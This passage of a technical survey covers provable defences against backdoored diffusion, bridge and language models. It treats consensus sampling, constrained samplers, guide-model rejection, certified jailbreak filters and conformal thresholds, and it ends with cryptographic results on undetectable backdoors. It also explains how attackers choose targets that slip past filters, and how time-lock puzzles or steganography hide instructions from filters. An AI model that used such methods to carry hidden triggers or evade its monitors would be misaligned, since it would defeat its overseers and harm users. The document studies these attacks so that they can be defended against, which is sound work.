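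For diffusion paths, the overlap between two models depends on the distance between their means at each step, measured in that step's standard deviations. If the squares of these distances add up to $D^2$ on every path, the overlap is $2\Phi(-D/2)$. An overlap of 0.2 requires $D\approx2.56$, or a KL divergence of 4.7 bits for the entire path. Over 1,000 equal steps, the two models' means could differ by only 0.08 standard deviations per step, counting all pixels together. At an average of 500 bits, the threshold in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the overlap would be about $10^{-39}$ and the algorithm would almost always abstain. The finished images may overlap more than the paths do, but nobody has an efficient way to compute their probabilities.

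The outputs of bridge models that restore images are more likely to overlap, because the models all estimate the same picture. But if their steps add little noise, each model's outputs are tightly concentrated, and even a small difference between their means can eliminate the overlap.

Taking the minimum separately at each step does not help. Vyas and colleagues did this for each token in language models with 350 million parameters and found an average divergence limit of 0.23 bits per token. Over 100 tokens, the limit grows to about 23 bits, or a factor of 7 million, which is too large to give a useful bound when the clean risk is one in a million. For the diffusion paths with an overlap of 0.2, taking one minimum over whole paths gives a limit of 2.3 bits, while taking 1,000 separate minima gives about 47 bits.

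Developers could train models to overlap. Vyas and colleagues trained all their models with the same random noise, which made the models generate similar images from the same starting noise. Sharing the noise does not compromise the safe models, because the noise is independent of the images. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* suggests steering all the models towards a common reference, such as a small model that is unlikely to hide anything harmful. Large models could give the small model short hints or check its finished output. The paper also describes a looser acceptance rule, which multiplies the acceptance probability by $2^L$, capped at 1. The risk limit rises by the same factor, so with $L=10$ and $R=20$ the limit is 20,480 times the safe models' average risk.

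The method also requires much more computation. With three models, 20 rounds and 1,000 steps per path, a single request can take 60,000 network evaluations instead of 1,000.

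## Constraining outputs whatever the model has learned

Consensus sampling still requires several models to be safe on the triggered input. A defender can drop this requirement by placing a trusted component after the generator to correct or reject its outputs. A proof that concerns only this component holds for any generator weights and any prompt, but the component must be able to recognise outputs in the harmful set $U$.

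### Projection onto a set with a formula

Suppose a diffusion model plans a robot's path, and every point $x$ of the path must stay on one side of a wall. The permitted side is $C=\{x:\ a\cdot x\le c\}$, where $a$ is a vector of length 1 that points towards the wall. Projection replaces a point with the nearest point of $C$:

$$\Pi_C(x)=x-\max(0,\ a\cdot x-c)\,a .$$

Taking the product of both sides with $a$ gives

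$$a\cdot\Pi_C(x)=\min(a\cdot x,\ c)\le c .$$

If the wall is 2 m away and a backdoored model outputs a point 3.5 m or 1,000 m away, the projection returns a point at 2 m. The probability that a path point lies beyond the wall is therefore 0 for every trigger, and the proof doesn't depend on any property of the network.

*Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (2025) projects after every denoising step. The last projection is enough for the guarantee, and the earlier ones let the network adapt the rest of the path. However, *Integration Matters* (2026) warns that repeatedly projecting noisy intermediate states can distort the denoising, and *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) notes that many constraints are meaningful only for clean data.

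Projection is harder when the permitted set is not convex. For example, if the permitted set is the region outside a round obstacle, the obstacle's centre has no single nearest permitted point. *Constrained Diffusion for Protein Design with Hard Structural Constraints* (2025) tested projection after each step under complicated geometric constraints. With all the constraints in force, the projection never converged. With only the global constraints, every sample satisfied them, but none had a realistic structure. The paper's own method satisfied the constraints every time and produced realistic structures in 97.8% of cases. *Efficient Diffusion Models under Nonconvex Equality and Inequality Constraints via Landing* (Jeon, Muehlebach and Tao, 2026) avoids searching for a nearest point and reports similar sample quality with much less computation.

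Whatever the sampler does, the defender can also test the finished output against the formula and abstain if the output fails. This test alone reduces the risk to 0, so the main benefit of a constrained sampler is that the system rarely has to abstain.

### Reflection and control barriers

A sampler can reflect a sample at the boundary instead of projecting it. If a value must stay between 0 and 1 and a step would take it from 0.9 to 1.2, reflection returns it to 0.8. In continuous time, the sampler adds an inward push that acts only at the boundary and is just strong enough to keep the sample inside.

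Reflection also works for bridge models. *Reflected Schrödinger Bridge for Constrained Generative Modeling* (2024) applied it to standard image benchmarks. *Reflected Schrödinger Bridge Matching* (2026) continues this work and describes the earlier training framework as resource-intensive. For images, the natural constraint is the permitted range of pixel values. Harmful and harmless images both satisfy this constraint, so it gives no protection against a backdoor.

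Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, use a control barrier function, a tool from control theory. This is a function $b(x)$ that is at least 0 exactly at the permitted points, such as the squared distance from an obstacle's centre minus its squared radius. The network proposes a direction and speed for each denoising step, and the method chooses the closest velocity $u$ that satisfies

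$$\nabla b(x)\cdot u+\varepsilon\,b(x)\ge0 .$$

The first term is the rate at which $b$ changes. After denoising for a time $s$, $b$ is therefore at least $b_0e^{-\varepsilon s}$, where $b_0$ is its starting value. A point that starts in the permitted region stays there. But the starting noise usually violates the constraint, which makes $b_0$ negative, and the lower bound then approaches 0 without reaching it. With $b_0=-1$ and $\varepsilon s=10$, $b$ may still be $-0.000045$.

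Xiao and colleagues nevertheless claim that the sampler satisfies the constraint within a finite time, "with almost probability 1". In their maze tests, violations of less than one millionth remained, which they attribute to computation errors or the gaps between steps. The sampler's exponential approach to the constraint could also explain them. Each denoising step took 0.106 seconds instead of 0.007, and the average planning score fell from 1.02 to 0.77, although the scores varied too much between runs for a precise comparison.

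A different condition removes the gap in the theorem. Yang, Jang and Han (2025), in *SafeFlowMatcher*, replace $\varepsilon b$ with a term that shrinks more slowly near the boundary. Let $v$ be the amount by which $b$ falls short of a small safety margin. Their condition makes $v$ fall at a rate of at least $\varepsilon v^\rho$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Then $v^{1-\rho}$ falls at a constant rate or faster, and $v$ reaches 0 within a time of

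$$\frac{v_0^{1-\rho}}{\varepsilon(1-\rho)},$$

where $v_0$ is the initial shortfall. For $v_0=1$, $\rho=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=4$, this time is 0.5, half of the sampling interval.

SafeFlowMatcher first lets the network plan a complete path without constraints and then corrects it. In 100 maze trials with two obstacles, three versions of SafeDiffuser left gaps in 69% to 100% of paths because points got stuck at an obstacle's edge, while SafeFlowMatcher left no gaps. Yang and colleagues also report that SafeFlowMatcher is 50 times faster, taking 0.023 seconds per path instead of 1.208, but this comparison gives it four correction steps and SafeDiffuser 256. With 256 correction steps, SafeFlowMatcher took 1.209 seconds, so it is faster because it stays safe with far fewer steps.

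The network's weights affect only the proposed velocity, so the theorem should still hold if the network has a backdoor. One exception is the centre of a round obstacle, where $\nabla b=0$ and no velocity satisfies the condition. Random noise almost never puts a point there, but a malicious trainer could train the network to move one there during the unconstrained first phase. Testing the finished path would catch this.

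*D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) combines barrier functions with a controller that refines the path at every denoising step, and tests the method on a physical robot arm. Such a controller matters because constraining the points of a planned path does not by itself constrain the robot's motion between them.

### Harm without a formula

*Integration Matters* notes that projection, reflection and barrier methods all require a formula for the constraint in advance, and Xiao and colleagues also require the formula to be differentiable. Keeping a robot away from an obstacle can be written as a formula because the distance between them is a known function of the robot's position, but no known function separates pornographic images from all others.

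A trained classifier can replace the missing formula. *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) used one to keep Mickey Mouse out of generated images. The character still appeared 10% of the time, which the paper describes as in line with the classifier's accuracy. Such a sampler can guarantee at most that the classifier's score stays below a threshold. It may also make the classifier's mistakes more common, because it changes the image until the score is low enough, which is also how an adversary searches for mistakes.

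When a bridge model restores an image, the input defines a constraint on the output. *Predict-Project-Renoise* lists exact consistency with observations among its hard constraints. Suppose a bridge model enlarges a 32 × 32 image to 128 × 128. Each input pixel should then equal the average of a 4 × 4 block in the output. The outputs that satisfy this condition form a convex set, and projecting onto it shifts all 16 pixels of a block by the same amount. If a block's average brightness is 0.9 and the corresponding input pixel is 0.2, the projection lowers each pixel in the block by 0.7, apart from a further correction to keep values in range.

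With this constraint, a backdoor could not replace a face with an unrelated picture, as the MixBridge attacks do, because the output must match the input when shrunk. A backdoor could still control the fine detail. The constraint also gives no protection when the model fills in a missing part, since the input contains no information about that part. No published work seems to have tested the constraint against backdoored bridges.

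### Rejection against a small trusted model

Domain certification replaces the formula with a trusted generator. The system of Emde and colleagues, called VALID, uses a capable language model $L$ and a small "guide" model $G$, which they train only on texts from the permitted subject. For a prompt $x$, $L$ proposes a text $y$ of $n$ tokens. The system returns $y$ if

$$\log_2\frac{L(y|x)}{G(y)}\le\kappa n,$$

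where $\kappa$ is the permitted difference in bits per token. Otherwise it tries again, and after $R$ failures it abstains. This is the rejection rule of CP-k with a trusted small model in place of the models trained on shards.

As with CP-k, one round returns $y$ with probability at most $2^{\kappa n}G(y)$, because a text with a higher probability under $L$ fails the test. Adding up $R$ rounds gives

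$$\boxed{\ \Pr[\text{output}=y\,|\,x]\le R\,2^{\kappa n}\,G(y)\quad\text{for every prompt }x.\ }$$

The right-hand side contains neither $L$ nor $x$, because $G$ never receives the prompt. Emde and colleagues designed the bound to address hostile prompts, but it also holds if $L$ has a backdoor, provided the defender runs $L$ and computes its probabilities. $G$ must be trained on clean data.

For a text of 20 tokens with $\kappa=5$ and $R=1$, the bound is $2^{100-160}$, or about $10^{-18}$, if $G$ gives each token a probability of 1/256, as it might for an unfamiliar subject. If $G$ gives each token a probability of 1/16, the bound exceeds 1 and doesn't restrict the text, which is what the defender wants for permitted texts.

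In the medical test, $L$ had 8 billion parameters and $G$ had 184 million. The table shows the share of questions from PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, for which the system produces the right answer and does not reject it.

| Limit on every forbidden text in the test set | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 66.7% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 47.7% |

The system rejected 15% of permitted answers at the $10^{-5}$ limit. Emde and colleagues recommend a limit of about $10^{-9}$, which is much closer to the last row.

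These limits apply to single texts. For all harmful texts of length $n$ together, the same derivation gives a risk of at most $R\,2^{\kappa n}G(U)$, where $G(U)$ is the probability that $G$ produces one of them. At $n=100$ and $\kappa=5.35$, the value that best separated medical texts from others, the factor $2^{\kappa n}$ is about $10^{161}$. The defender would have to show that $G(U)$ is smaller than $10^{-161}$, which no feasible amount of sampling can do.

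A guide model is also better at identifying a text's subject than at detecting harm. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year." This is correct if the user asked how often to file a tax return but bad advice if they asked how often to shower, and $G$ is given only the answer. They also expect $G$ to confuse similar sentences with opposite meanings, so it could let through a dangerous dose described in fluent medical language.

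### A guide model for images

For images, the guide would be a small diffusion model trained on vetted images. The defender could compare whole denoising paths, as Vyas and colleagues did, and accept a path only if the large model makes it at most $2^\kappa$ times as likely as the guide does. Here $\kappa$ is now the limit for the entire path. The risk is then at most $R\,2^\kappa G(U)$. If a million samples from the guide contain no harmful image, $G(U)$ is at most 0.000003 with 95% confidence. With $\kappa=10$ and one round, the risk would be at most about 0.3% for every prompt and trigger.

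Ten bits are very few, however. If one in 1,000 of the guide's images fits the prompt "a red car", then even a perfect generator of red cars makes its images 1,000 times as likely as the guide does. Matching the prompt alone uses up the ten bits and leaves none for differences in quality. The 500-bit threshold that Vyas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 would make the bound too loose to guarantee anything.

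For a bridge model, a guide that ignores the input would rarely produce the right face. If the guide receives the input, it also receives the trigger, so $G(U)$ becomes its risk on the triggered image. That risk may well be low, because the attacker did not train the guide, but the defender cannot measure it without the trigger.

### Certified checks on prompts

The defender can also check the request before it reaches the generator. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced the first certified method of this kind, erase-and-check. It addresses attacks that append at most $d$ tokens to a harmful prompt so that a safety filter no longer flags it. The method runs the filter on the full prompt and on the versions with the last 1, 2, …, $d$ tokens erased. If the filter flags any of them, the system refuses.

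One of these versions is the original harmful prompt, so if the filter detects that prompt without an attack, the system also detects it with any added ending of up to $d$ tokens. The detection rate under attack is therefore at least the filter's ordinary detection rate, which we can measure without examples of attacks. Kumar and colleagues measured a rate of 92% on 520 harmful prompts with Llama 2 as the filter. DistilBERT, a smaller model they had trained for the task, detected all 120 of its test prompts, which shows with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below about 2.5%.

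The number of checks depends on where the attacker may insert tokens. If the attacker can add up to 20 tokens only at the end, the method needs 21 checks, and the system accepted 97% to 98% of safe prompts. If the added tokens can be anywhere, the system must try every subset. A 30-token prompt has about 770,000 subsets of up to six tokens. With DistilBERT, checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt on average. More checks also create more opportunities for false alarms. If each check independently had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 21 checks would reject about 2% of safe prompts, and 770,000 would reject almost all of them.

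Later methods test randomly altered copies of the prompt. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) replace random tokens and average a safety detector's outputs over the copies. They find the worst case with the Neyman–Pearson argument, summing over possible copies of the prompt instead of integrating over Gaussian noise.

The paper's certificate covered 2.02 changed tokens on average for a detector based on GPT-4o. For a Llama-3-8B detector it covered 6.41, when the attacker could change only a region at the end of the prompt. Real attacks often use 20 tokens, which are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, so no good detector could keep the same verdict for every 20-token ending. A stronger attack reduced the robustness of most of the deterministic defences the paper tested to nearly 0%, which shows why a proof is useful.

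Another defence, SmoothLLM, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt. Its original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once a fixed number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) allows a small probability that the attack still works. This is more realistic, but the defender has to estimate that probability from known attacks, and it may be higher for a new one. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) removes tokens at random because Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) is another variant that claims a guarantee.

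None of these checks covers a typical backdoor. They are designed for harmful requests that an attacker has disguised, but a backdoor can respond to a harmless request that contains a trigger word. If a user asks for a picture of a dog and adds the trigger, erasing the trigger leaves a harmless request, which any filter should accept. Under cryptographic assumptions, some disguised requests also escape every efficient filter.

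### Filters on finished outputs

An output filter examines the generated image, whether a trigger or a jailbreak produced it. Randomized smoothing can make such a filter robust to small changes. Suppose an image filter flags noisy copies of a harmful image with probability 0.99, where the noise has standard deviation 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The majority verdict then stays the same for every image within a distance of $0.25\times2.33\approx0.58$. Changing each colour value of a 128 × 128 image by only 0.01 moves it by 2.2, which is outside this range. The certificate also covers only images close to one that the filter already catches. No published concept filter for text-to-image models seems to have a proof that it catches every image of a concept.

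Conformal methods instead limit the average error, by choosing the filter's threshold on a set of labelled examples. *CORA* (2026) applies one to agents that operate a phone. A model gives each proposed action a risk score, and the agent carries out the action only if the score is low enough. With $n$ examples, CORA chooses the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{(\text{harmful examples that pass})+1}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

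For $n=999$ and $\alpha=0.01$, at most nine harmful examples may pass. The added 1 stands for the next, unseen action. If that action comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 cases. At most ten of these can be harmful and pass, so the probability that the next action is harmful and passes is at most 1%. The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the examples and the new case is equally likely.

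The 1% is a share of all proposed actions. CORA also describes it as a share of the actions the agent carries out, but the harmful share of those can be higher. If only 20% of proposed actions pass, the same guarantee allows 5% of those to be harmful. *MultiRisk* (2025) extends threshold setting to several risks at once, such as harmfulness and uncertainty in a language model's answers.

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, calculate an upper limit on the average risk of a language model's outputs. An average risk score of 2% on 1,000 test prompts gives a limit of a little over 3% with 95% confidence. They define risk as the score a guardrail model assigns, so if the guardrail is 99% sure that a harmful text is safe, the text counts as a risk of only 0.01. As printed, their theorem also applies the limit to each output with 95% probability, which does not follow. If one output in ten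 has a risk of 1 and the others have a risk of 0, the limit is usually only slightly above 10%, yet 10% of outputs exceed it.

The methods differ in which attacks they cover and in the data they need:

| Check | Attacks covered | Remaining error | Must the data resemble attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | Up to $d$ added tokens | Undisguised harmful prompts that the filter misses | No |
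| Smoothed prompt detector | A few changed tokens | Harmful prompts without a large enough certificate | No |
| SmoothLLM certificate | Attacks that usually fail after small changes | Attacks that survive the changes | Yes |
| Smoothed image filter | Small changes to an image it flags | Harmful images it does not flag | No |
| Conformal threshold | Only those represented in the calibration data | The chosen average $\alpha$ | Yes |

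### When the attacker selects the filter's mistakes

Suppose a filter passes 100 of 10,000 harmful test images, a miss rate of 1%. An attacker with a copy of the filter can try harmful images until one passes, which takes about 100 attempts on average. If the attacker makes that image the target of a backdoor, the filter misses it on every triggered request, so the triggered risk is 1. The conformal guarantee still holds for images like those in the test set, but the attacker's images come from a different distribution.

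Keeping the filter secret helps only a little. An attacker who plants 100 backdoors with randomly chosen targets has a 63% chance that at least one target passes the filter. Adding known attacks to the calibration data does not restore the guarantee, because the attacker can choose the target after the defender has fixed the threshold.

Repeated attempts make an imperfect filter less safe. Kang and colleagues let the language model revise any statement that the guardrail flags. They prove that, under their assumptions, the final outputs follow the model's original distribution restricted to texts that the guardrail accepts. If a backdoored model produces only harmful outputs on a trigger, every output the guardrail accepts is a mistake. Even if the attacker has not chosen the target to evade the filter, and the filter independently misses 1% of the outputs, a system that tries once and then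 abstains has a 1% risk of producing a harmful output when triggered. The risk rises to 18% with up to 20 attempts and to 100% with unlimited attempts.

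## Limits set by cryptography

An attacker can exploit a filter's mistakes, so a defender may prefer to inspect the model itself and reject it if it contains a backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that no practical inspection can reliably detect backdoors in certain kinds of model, and that filters have similar limits. These theorems rule out some ways of proving that the triggered risk is small.

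### Computational indistinguishability

Let $M$ be a model from honest training and $\tilde M$ one from a malicious trainer. An inspector runs an algorithm $A$ that answers 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean". Its advantage is

$$\Big|\Pr[A(\tilde M)=1]-\Pr[A(M)=1]\Big| .$$

The advantage is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. If $A$ has unlimited running time, its largest possible advantage is the total variation distance between the two distributions of models. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with a size parameter $n$, such as the length of a secret key. The two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if the advantage of every efficient algorithm shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in $n$, as $2^{-n}$ does.

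Two distributions can be far apart and still be indistinguishable in this sense. A pseudorandom generator that stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits can produce at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible strings, so the total variation distance between its output and the uniform distribution is almost 1. But trying every seed would take about 11 trillion years at $10^{18}$ seeds a second.

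Nobody has proved that such problems are hard, so the theorems depend on assumptions. One of the mildest is that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but hard to invert.

### Undetectable backdoors in classifiers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor for a classifier as a pair of algorithms. The first trains the classifier and returns a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier's answer flips.

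Their black-box theorem shows that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient inspector can detect by only querying the model. The trigger is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs cannot make a new one. However, the model has to verify the signature, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that an inspector who reads the weights can easily discover this step.

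A white-box inspector receives every weight and the training data (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026). Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove undetectability against this inspector only for special networks. Their main example has one hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The theorem holds for any data distribution if certain lattice problems, on which much of modern cryptography relies, are hard. They prove a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

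In the main example, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer. Proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would not rule out this backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers.

The triggers can be very short. In $d$ dimensions their length is about $d^{c}$, where the attacker can choose any small positive $c$. For a CIFAR-10 image and $c=0.1$, the length is about 2.2, ignoring constant factors. The same trigger works on every input, so anyone who sees an image with and without it can add it to other images.

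An undetectable backdoor is not necessarily useful. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that anyone can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs for this lattice-based construction without the key. The backdoor therefore gives its owner no advantage over other attackers.

Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a trainer can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes its weights. A user would at least notice that fine-tuning had no effect.

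These theorems assume a malicious trainer and do not show that poisoned data can produce such backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think it probably cannot, because existing defences detect statistical traces of poisoning inside trained networks. A theorem by Kaneko also suggests this, since it shows that efficient poisoning cannot install a trigger rule that is hard to learn.

### Obfuscated networks and newer constructions

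*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided that the honest developer also obfuscates the network before release. Obfuscation makes a program's code hard to understand without changing what the program does. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs of the same size that compute the same function. Under these assumptions, every procedure that trains and then obfuscates a network has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient white-box inspector can detect. As with signatures, seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

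For language models, the trigger must be hidden in text instead of in small changes to numerical inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore also assume a steganographic function, which conceals a message in ordinary-looking text.

The condition on the honest developer is restrictive, because developers who publish model weights normally publish them unobfuscated. An obfuscated network would stand out. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe this kind of obfuscation as far from practical.

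Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) study ordinary pre-trained image classifiers in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. The distribution of honestly trained weights is unknown, so they add a little Gaussian noise to the clean weights to create a known distribution for comparison. Distinguishing noisy clean models from backdoored models is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting slightly higher variance along an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates.

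On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 93.5% to 99.6% of triggered images, depending on the network. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. But the backdoor reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, while the proof assumes that the noisy clean model computes the same function as the original. An inspector who knew the original accuracy could detect a loss of eight points almost every time with 1,000 labelled images. This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that the advantage vanishes as networks grow and gives no value for a particular size.

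The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues withstands inspection even with unlimited computing power. It applies to networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $d$ input values into $\ell$ numbers. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is $\sqrt{\ell/d}$. For $d=3{,}072$ and $\ell=30$, this is about 0.1. If a model is equally likely to be honest or backdoored, the best possible test is therefore right at most 55% of the time. The backdoor lets its owner change any input considerably while the output stays almost the same. In a model that restores images, this would be different from producing an output in $U$.

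| Construction | Models covered | What the inspector has | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues) | Any classifier | Queries | One-way functions |
| Random features (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues) | One hidden layer with random weights | Weights and data | Hard lattice problems |
| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Networks obfuscated before release | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
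| Sparse signal (Choudhary and colleagues) | Pre-trained image classifiers with noisy weights | Weights | Hardness of sparse PCA |
| Random compression (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights and unlimited computation | None |

None of these theorems covers diffusion or bridge models, and no published work seems to extend them to such models. The signature argument does not require the output to be a class label. If we treat the sampler's random numbers as part of the input, the argument should also work for a bridge model, because an input image has room for a signature. Obfuscation would probably work too, but would be just as impractical. The other white-box proofs are harder to transfer because they rely on a random first layer or on a signal that only has to raise one class score, whereas a backdoored generator has to produce an entire picture.

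### No certificate from inspection alone

Suppose an efficient inspection certifies that no trigger can raise a model's risk above one half, and it certifies 99% of clean models. If no efficient algorithm can distinguish clean models from backdoored ones with an advantage of more than 0.001, the inspection also certifies at least 98.9% of backdoored models, and almost all of those certificates are false. An efficient inspection can avoid these errors only by rejecting nearly every clean model too. This argument applies to any efficient inspection, including those not yet invented, wherever an undetectable backdoor exists.

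The argument does not apply to certificates that change how the system runs, such as consensus sampling, because they do not depend on determining whether the model is clean. It also does not apply to the bound for random starting noise, which holds for any weights. If a diffusion model's clean risk is $10^{-12}$, a trigger of length 2.2 in the starting noise cannot raise the risk above $10^{-6}$.

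Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that randomized smoothing also works on a malicious model that outputs a single bounded number, as long as the trigger is much smaller than the noise.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on filters that surround an untrusted language model. The main theorem states that, for any generator of innocent prompts that vary a great deal, there are a language model and a generator of adversarial prompts that can make the model produce harmful outputs. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell these adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.

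The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, and extra processors do not speed this up. If a prompt hides an instruction in a puzzle that takes 10 seconds to solve, a model that spends 30 seconds on an answer can solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs for only 0.1 seconds cannot detect that the prompt contains an instruction.

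This theorem depends on the filter having less computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a defender with an equally powerful trusted filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and that someone would have to make sure the filter was safe. The argument is less convincing for image generation, because a trusted model that interprets prompts well may be unable to generate images. A defender could let such a filter use as much computation to check a prompt as the image model uses to generate the picture, and the theorem does not rule this out.

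It also does not apply if the permitted prompts vary too little. If a service offers a menu of 1,000 prompts, an attacker's choice of prompt carries only about ten bits, too few to hide a puzzle. This defence is not available for bridge models, because users supply the input photographs.

Two further theorems cover filters that can run longer than the model, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker. In the first, the model and the attacker share a secret key. If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time filter without the key can recognise the attacker's prompts. In the second, the model has a public key that is also available to the filter, and the proof assumes public-key encryption. A model that responds to prompts made with a secret key is a backdoored model, so a stronger filter does not protect against a malicious trainer.

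Real attackers may be unable to build such models. An attacker who can only poison data would have to use examples to teach the network to carry out cryptographic computations. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main theorem may behave in a contrived way, but argue that attacks that once seemed artificial have caused real damage, such as a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The theorems show that no weaker filter works for every possible model, but not how common such exceptions are.

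The order of the quantifiers matters even more for output filters, because the definition of harm in the proof depends on the model. For every language model, there are a second model and a definition of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful by that definition, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's outputs. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model, again assuming time-lock puzzles. The theorem does not apply if the defender fixes the set of harmful outputs $U$ first and can easily check whether an output is in it, as with many openly pornographic images. It is more relevant to harm that is hard to recognise, such as a message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture.

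A filter could also rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. Ball and colleagues use watermarks, hidden statistical marks in a text that survive some kinds of editing, to show that this can fail too. If a watermark survives every edit the filter may make, an adversarial prompt can carry its signal through the filter in the same way. The theorem does not rule out rewriting that destroys the watermark while preserving what the user asked for.

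### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. They use random self-reducibility, a property that allows a function's value at any input to be computed from its values at random inputs.

Suppose the correct function $f$ multiplies a whole number from 0 to 99 by 7 and keeps the last two digits. A backdoored model $\tilde f$ is right everywhere except at $x=3$, where it returns 99 instead of 21. To evaluate it safely, the defender draws a random number $z$, adds it to $x$, and computes

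$$\tilde f(x+z)-\tilde f(z),$$

keeping only the last two digits throughout. For $z=40$, the model returns 1 at 43 and 80 at 40. The difference is $-79$, which becomes 21 after adding 100.

The attacker chose $x$, but each of the two queries is equally likely to be any of the 100 numbers. The method fails only if one of the queries is 3, which has a probability of 2%. If the defender repeats the method 15 times with new random numbers and takes the majority answer, the probability of an error falls to about $1.5\times10^{-10}$. Randomized smoothing instead queries points close to $x$, and an attacker can corrupt all of them.

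Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call such a procedure a mitigator. A local mitigator returns a safe answer for a single input, while a global mitigator returns an entire clean model. Either result must be almost the same as a reference that does not depend on the suspicious model, whatever backdoor the attacker chose. The suspicious model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few random examples. The only security assumption is that the correct function has a known structure.

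The subtraction trick fails when inputs must stay in a bounded region, as pixel values do, because $x+z$ may fall outside it. For a function close to linear on a bounded convex region, the local mitigator instead draws two random points on a line with $x$, each of which, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the region. It fits a line through the model's outputs at the two points and evaluates that line at $x$. It repeats this several times and takes the median of the results.

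In many dimensions, both points usually lie far from $x$ and close together, so extending the line magnifies small errors. For a final error of at most $\delta$ in $d$ dimensions, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to within $\delta/(20d)$ on most inputs, which is $\delta/61{,}440$ for $d=3{,}072$. The number of queries does not grow with $d$. The mitigator needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of $d$. A version for polynomials of degree $q$ magnifies errors by a factor of order $(dq^2)^q$, which is about 150 million before constants for $q=2$ and the same $d$.

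The global mitigator applies to functions of bits. Any such function is a weighted sum of parity patterns, each of which depends only on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. The theorem requires uniformly random inputs and a correct function that is close to one whose nonzero weights are all at least $\tau$ in size. If $\tau=0.3$ and both the suspicious model and this nearby function have an average squared error of at most 0.0025, their weights differ by at most 0.1 on every pattern. In the suspicious model, patterns absent from the nearby function therefore have weights of at most 0.1 in size, while the others have weights of at least 0.2. This gap lets the defender read the correct list of patterns from any accurate model, backdoored or not. The defender then estimates the weights from fresh, trusted examples, so only the list of patterns comes from the suspicious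 model.

If the correct function has no structure, for example because it assigns a random bit to every input, its value at one input reveals nothing about its value at any other. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that a black-box mitigator then needs about as much information as it would need to learn the function from scratch. They note that Christiano and colleagues proved a similar result for defenders who can read the model's code.

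### A symmetry for image generation

A similar method for a bridge model would replace the user's image with several random images and assemble the restored picture from the model's outputs. Each random image, taken alone, would have to follow the distribution of clean inputs, and the assembled picture would have to be harmless whenever all the outputs are. If the model's average risk on clean inputs is $p$ and the method makes two queries, the chance that either output is harmful is at most $2p$. This bound would not depend on the size of the trigger, so the method would cover the large patches for which input noise fails.

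One query cannot be enough, because if its distribution is the same for every image, the model's answer contains no information about the image the user wants to restore. In the linear example, neither $x+z$ nor $z$ alone reveals anything about $x$, but together they determine it.

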